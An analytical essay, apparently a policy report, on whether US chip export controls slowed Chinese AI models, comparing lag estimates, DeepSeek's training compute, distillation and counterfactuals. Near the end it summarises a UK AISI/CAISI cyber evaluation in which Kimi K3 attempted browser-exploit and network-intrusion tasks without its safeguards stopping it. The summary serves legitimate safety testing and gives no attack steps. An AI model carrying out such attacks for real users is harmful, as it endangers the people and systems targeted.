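CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, estimated a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested by that spring. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of about two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On three mathematics contests, V4 scored within three percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but both models got nearly everything right, so the contests could barely distinguish them. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private, V4 scored 44 percent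 and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. The private test is better evidence of general ability because developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen.

The lag then seemed to shrink. On 16 July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which beat the newest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of web programming. Many articles, including Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), treated this as a turning point. More careful comparisons showed a smaller advance, and their results again depended on the test.

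| Measurement | Chinese or open model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese model at each date | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| UK AISI, cyber tests, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01, using ECI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01, using Artificial Analysis, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 |

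The last two rows come from *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), which measured Kimi K3 in two ways. The index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis gives 58 percent of its weight to agents and short coding problems, where Kimi K3 is strong. The ECI covers more subjects, including advanced mathematics, where Kimi K3 did worse than an OpenAI model seven months older. *Kimi K3*, an article by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert in the newsletter Interconnects, put the new lag at three to five months, down from a debated six to nine. thezvi guessed six months in *On Kimi K3*.

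The British government's AI Security Institute also found that the lag in hacking ability had narrowed. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. The leading open-weight models it named were Chinese.

Other trackers report the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 10 to 15 percent on average over the year to mid-2026 and at 6 percent in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reported that it was about 3 percent by October. These figures show the gap narrowing, but its size is hard to interpret. Stanford's AI Index had already found a gap of only 2.7 percent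 in March, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), when Bloomberg Intelligence still saw a much larger one.

The newest reports are mixed. In late October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis index, three points behind the best American model, according to 박 (2026, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*). A month later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that China's lag could grow to as much as nine months.

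Together, the broader tests suggest that Chinese models were four to eight months behind in 2026, probably a little closer than in earlier years. A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean a smaller difference in ability, because progress has sped up. According to scaling01, the length of software task that leading models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model five months behind the leader can complete tasks only about 40 percent as long.

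These comparisons also leave out models that American companies have built but not released publicly. Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. Based on past trends, scaling01 projected that Chinese developers would match it in March 2027, 11 months later.

### What DeepSeek's efficiency shows

Critics of the controls often cite DeepSeek, which reported that the final training run of its V3 model took 2.788 million H800 chip-hours. A cluster of 2,000 H800s could do that in 58 days. Meta had used about eleven times as many chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier.

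The figure is believable. V3's training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so each chip averaged

3.3 × 10^24 ÷ (2.788 million × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 330 trillion operations per second

This is a third of the H800's top 16-bit speed, and Meta's chips averaged about the same. DeepSeek therefore saved chip time mainly by designing a model that needed fewer operations. For each token, V3 uses about an eleventh as many parameters as Llama.

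The compute figure reported for V3 covers only the final run, not the experiments and failed attempts before it. ChinaTalk raised it by half because Chinese labs have reasons to understate their compute, and estimated that all training in China takes about 298 million H100-equivalent hours a year. On that estimate, V3's reported run was about 1 percent of a year's national training. The run shows that a skilled team could train one good model with little compute, but not that a country could keep up with the frontier that way.

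It is also a poor test of whether a well-designed chip control would work, because the first rule left the H800 legal. Efficient methods don't remove the advantage of having more chips, since an American lab can use the same methods on a bigger cluster.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview quoted by AI Frontiers that money had never been the difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Wang Qi, an executive at Tencent's cloud business, suggested in 2025 that chip shortages could slow the adoption of AI by making it scarcer or more expensive to run. Researchers at Moonshot were shocked when Lambert joked that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand H100s to work with.

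Chinese executives have an interest in blaming US export controls, but their companies' behaviour supports the complaint. DeepSeek had to limit access to its service after releasing R1 in January 2025, presumably because it couldn't meet demand. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers soon after it launched Kimi K3. Both companies could train a strong model before they could serve it to everyone who wanted it.

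Open-weight releases let Chinese developers get around part of this problem, because other companies can run the models on their own chips. CAISI tested V4 in the cloud on Nvidia H200s and B200s, which DeepSeek could not freely buy. In the 30 days to early October 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. China Daily counted several other Chinese models in OpenRouter's top ten.

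American companies use these models too. US officials have considered discouraging this, or making companies liable for security breaches if they host Chinese models, according to an Axios report that Lambert quotes. Chip controls can limit how many customers DeepSeek serves from its own data centres, but they don't stop an American company from running DeepSeek's model on American chips.

### Why a large compute gap produced a small model gap

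According to Epoch AI's data, xAI's Grok 4 took about 100 times as much compute to train as Alibaba's Qwen3 235B Thinking, which came out in the same month, July 2025. Yet Grok 4 scored 147.4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Qwen3 scored 145.3, a difference within the margin of error. OpenAI's GPT-5 followed in August with a score of 150 and used perhaps 14 times as much training compute as Qwen3.

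A simple calculation shows how surprising this is. If algorithmic progress halves the necessary compute every nine months, a developer with 14 times less compute than the leader would reach the leader's present ability after

9 × log₂(14) ≈ 34 months

China lagged by an average of seven months. The nine-month estimate may be too slow for recent models, and OpenAI has not published GPT-5's training compute, but neither problem seems large enough to explain a fivefold difference.

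Part of the explanation is that catching up takes fewer resources than leading. American labs run many experiments that fail, and a follower can see which ideas succeeded. Chinese labs also have fewer customers to serve, which Lambert thinks lets them put a larger share of their compute into training.

Distillation from stronger American models is a more disputed explanation. The House Select Committee on the CCP, a congressional committee on competition with China, lists extracting American models' abilities among the ways Chinese firms advance. After Kimi K3's release, however, Lambert judged that distillation had contributed relatively little, and Michiel Bakker of MIT and Google DeepMind thought it could not explain the results alone (The Decoder, *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*). If the lag grows to nine months as American efforts to prevent distillation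 take effect, that would suggest the skeptics underestimated it, although tighter chip controls could produce the same result.

American companies' experience also shows that more chips don't guarantee a better model. Google has about a quarter of the world's AI compute, more than any other company, but in July 2026 Lambert placed its best released model below those of Moonshot and Z.ai, one of them a start-up with roughly 300 employees. The ranking was partly a matter of timing, because Google had delayed its flagship model for months after it missed performance targets.

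Compute still matters. The leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have access to far more of it than any Chinese lab. But the record since 2022 contradicts the assumption that a developer without huge numbers of the best chips would fall far behind.

### What would have happened without the controls

China's lag in AI doesn't by itself show what the controls achieved. Without them, China might have been just as far behind for lack of money or experience, or it might have taken the lead. Each of the main interpretations of the record depends on a guess about how China would have done with free access to Nvidia's chips after 2022, which nobody can observe.

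Many supporters think the controls worked, though Chinese companies partly got around them. Sanders, an expert, argues in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* that even with current smuggling, the controls impose a large extra cost on Chinese AI. China's small share of the world's compute, the high prices Chinese buyers pay and the complaints of Chinese executives support this view. It can also explain China's good models, since so much of the country's compute was rented or smuggled. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis made a similar point about Kimi K3, noting how easily Chinese companies can rent chips abroad.

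Others think it is too early to judge. Chinese companies bought A100s, A800s and H800s with the computing power of about 217,000 H100s before October 2023, and those chips kept working. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total stock grew at the same rate, it was about 3.2 million H100e at the end of 2023, and the old Chinese purchases were

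217,000 ÷ 3.2 million ≈ 7 percent

of it. By the end of 2025 the same chips were about 1 percent of the world's stock. Old stockpiles can therefore explain why the controls had little visible effect in 2024, when DeepSeek trained V3, but they are a weak explanation for Kimi K3 in 2026.

This view also led AI Frontiers to suggest in July 2025 that the gap in models might widen over the next year or two as American companies built much larger clusters, though it noted that the gap was narrowing at the time. A year later, most measurements showed a narrower gap. The prediction could still prove right, because American labs are reportedly building models several times the size of Kimi K3 and the memory controls began to have their full effect only in 2026. But the argument for waiting is weaker four years after the first rule.

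The most critical view is that the controls failed or backfired. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, called the policy largely a failure "since day one" and argued that cutting American firms off from the whole Chinese market hurt the United States more than it helped. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* also considered the effect limited, citing the popularity of Chinese open models. The narrowing lag supports the claim that the controls failed to hold back Chinese models, and the growth of Chinese chipmakers gives some support to the claim that the policy backfired commercially.

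Some also argue that scarcity made Chinese labs better. Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind pointed out that Moonshot built its own software system, Mooncake, because it didn't have enough chips. The shortage did lead Moonshot to become more efficient, but the controls backfired in this case only if Moonshot would have built worse models with more chips. Chinese labs don't act as if they believe that, since they have gone to great trouble and expense to get more.

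The lag may have other causes. Chinese AI companies earn and raise far less money than American labs, which also had a head start. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI research institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough. His estimate is longer than any lag Epoch AI measured, but it suggests that much of the original gap had little to do with chip controls.

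The French company Mistral offers a rough comparison. It could buy Nvidia's best chips freely, yet its Medium 3 model scored 134.9 on the ECI in May 2025, while DeepSeek's R1 had scored 139.3 in January. Free access to chips was not enough to keep Mistral up with the frontier. This supports the view that money and talent matter a great deal, but it doesn't show that the controls were harmless, because a lab that can do as much with few chips as DeepSeek did may be the kind that would have gained most from having more.

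The evidence best fits a modest effect. The controls reduced the compute that Chinese companies owned, raised the cost of what they could still get, and made it harder for them to serve customers. They probably also delayed the best Chinese models, but nothing published so far can separate that delay from the delay caused by having less money and starting later.

The remote access rule may be a better test, because it could remove a large part of Chinese companies' compute on a known date. If rented chips were helping Chinese labs keep up, new Chinese models should fall further behind some months after the February 2027 deadline. If they don't, it will be harder to argue that leaks explain the small gap.

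### Safety and the race with China

For people who worry mainly about dangerous AI, a Chinese lag is useful only if someone uses the time well. Hacking is one area where this could matter. Before Kimi K3's weights came out, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether the model could turn 41 known flaws in web browser software into working attacks. It never gained full control of a target, while the leading American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models succeeded in six and seven.

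Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks. If the controls delayed such a model by even a few months, defenders had that much longer to repair their systems before anyone could download it. This is a real but temporary benefit. Lambert, who opposes heavy restrictions on open models, considers even nine months a very short time to prepare.

The controls may also have made open releases more likely. Dean Ball, an OpenAI strategist and former government adviser, thinks Chinese labs publish their weights partly because they lack the chips to serve customers themselves. That would be bad for safety, because a developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. But the chip shortage was probably a minor cause. Ball attributes three quarters of Beijing's tolerance of open releases to its failure to see the risks. Lambert thinks Chinese labs originally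 published models to win users and attention, especially in Silicon Valley. Xi Jinping also publicly endorsed open-source AI in the week that Kimi K3 appeared.

The rivalry with China has also made domestic safety rules harder to defend. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, used Kimi K3 to argue against proposals that federal agencies approve new models before release. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) quotes him as writing, "This is how you lose the AI race". This argument would be available whenever a Chinese model did well, with or without export controls. The controls were supposed to weaken it by giving the United States a comfortable lead, but a lead of four to eight months has not been enough.
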